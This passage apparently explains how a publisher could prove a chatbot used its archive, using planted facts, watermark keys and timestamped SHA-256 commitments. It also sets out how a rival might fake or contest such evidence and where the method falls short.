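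The publisher with three licensees has a similar problem. A rival might claim the publisher's archive as its own, or falsely accuse a chatbot of using the rival's documents.

The rival could invent its evidence afterwards. If it tests the chatbot's answers with 1,000 green-list keys, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.001, even if nobody marked anything. It could also ask the chatbot about obscure subjects and claim to have planted the answers, which might even include the publisher's invented chip.

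The rival could also copy the archive, add its own planted facts and republish it. A chatbot that loads this copy would answer both companies' probes correctly. The rival's copy would contain both sets of planted facts, while the publisher's archive would contain only its own, which suggests that the publisher's came first. But the rival may have removed some of the publisher's facts, and file dates are weak evidence because they are easy to change.

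A dated commitment gives better evidence. VOW's setup record is meant for model providers, but a publisher could adapt the idea. Before releasing the archive, it would compute

C = SHA-256(key, planted facts, probes, cut-off, random number)

and have an independent timestamping service record C. The random number stops others from guessing the contents. In a dispute, the publisher reveals the inputs and anyone can recompute C. A match proves that the publisher had chosen exactly these facts and this test by that date. A separate code for each fact would let it reveal 20 and save the other 30 for later, since anyone can post a revealed fact online and spoil it as evidence.

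A rival could also register thousands of commitments and reveal only the one that fits. Luan and colleagues warn of the same problem with setup records. A court should therefore ask how many commitments the claimant made and multiply the p-value by that number, though a rival might hide some under other names. With planted facts, a strict cut-off for the number of hits largely solves the problem. If the chance of a hit is 2% per probe, a rival would need about 25,000 lists to expect one with five hits in 20 probes, and about 600 billion to expect one with ten.

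This calculation assumes that the facts are invented. A rival could instead commit to obscure true facts, or to planted facts it found in the publisher's archive. Testing the probes on systems that have neither company's documents would expose many of the true facts, and the publisher's earlier commitment would expose the copied ones.

If the publisher also commits to a hash of the marked archive, it can prove that it held those documents on that date. It would still need drafts, contracts or earlier publications to show that it owned them. The commitment also does not show how the facts reached the chatbot. A dishonest owner could post them on a public website, wait for the chatbot's search to find them and then allege theft.
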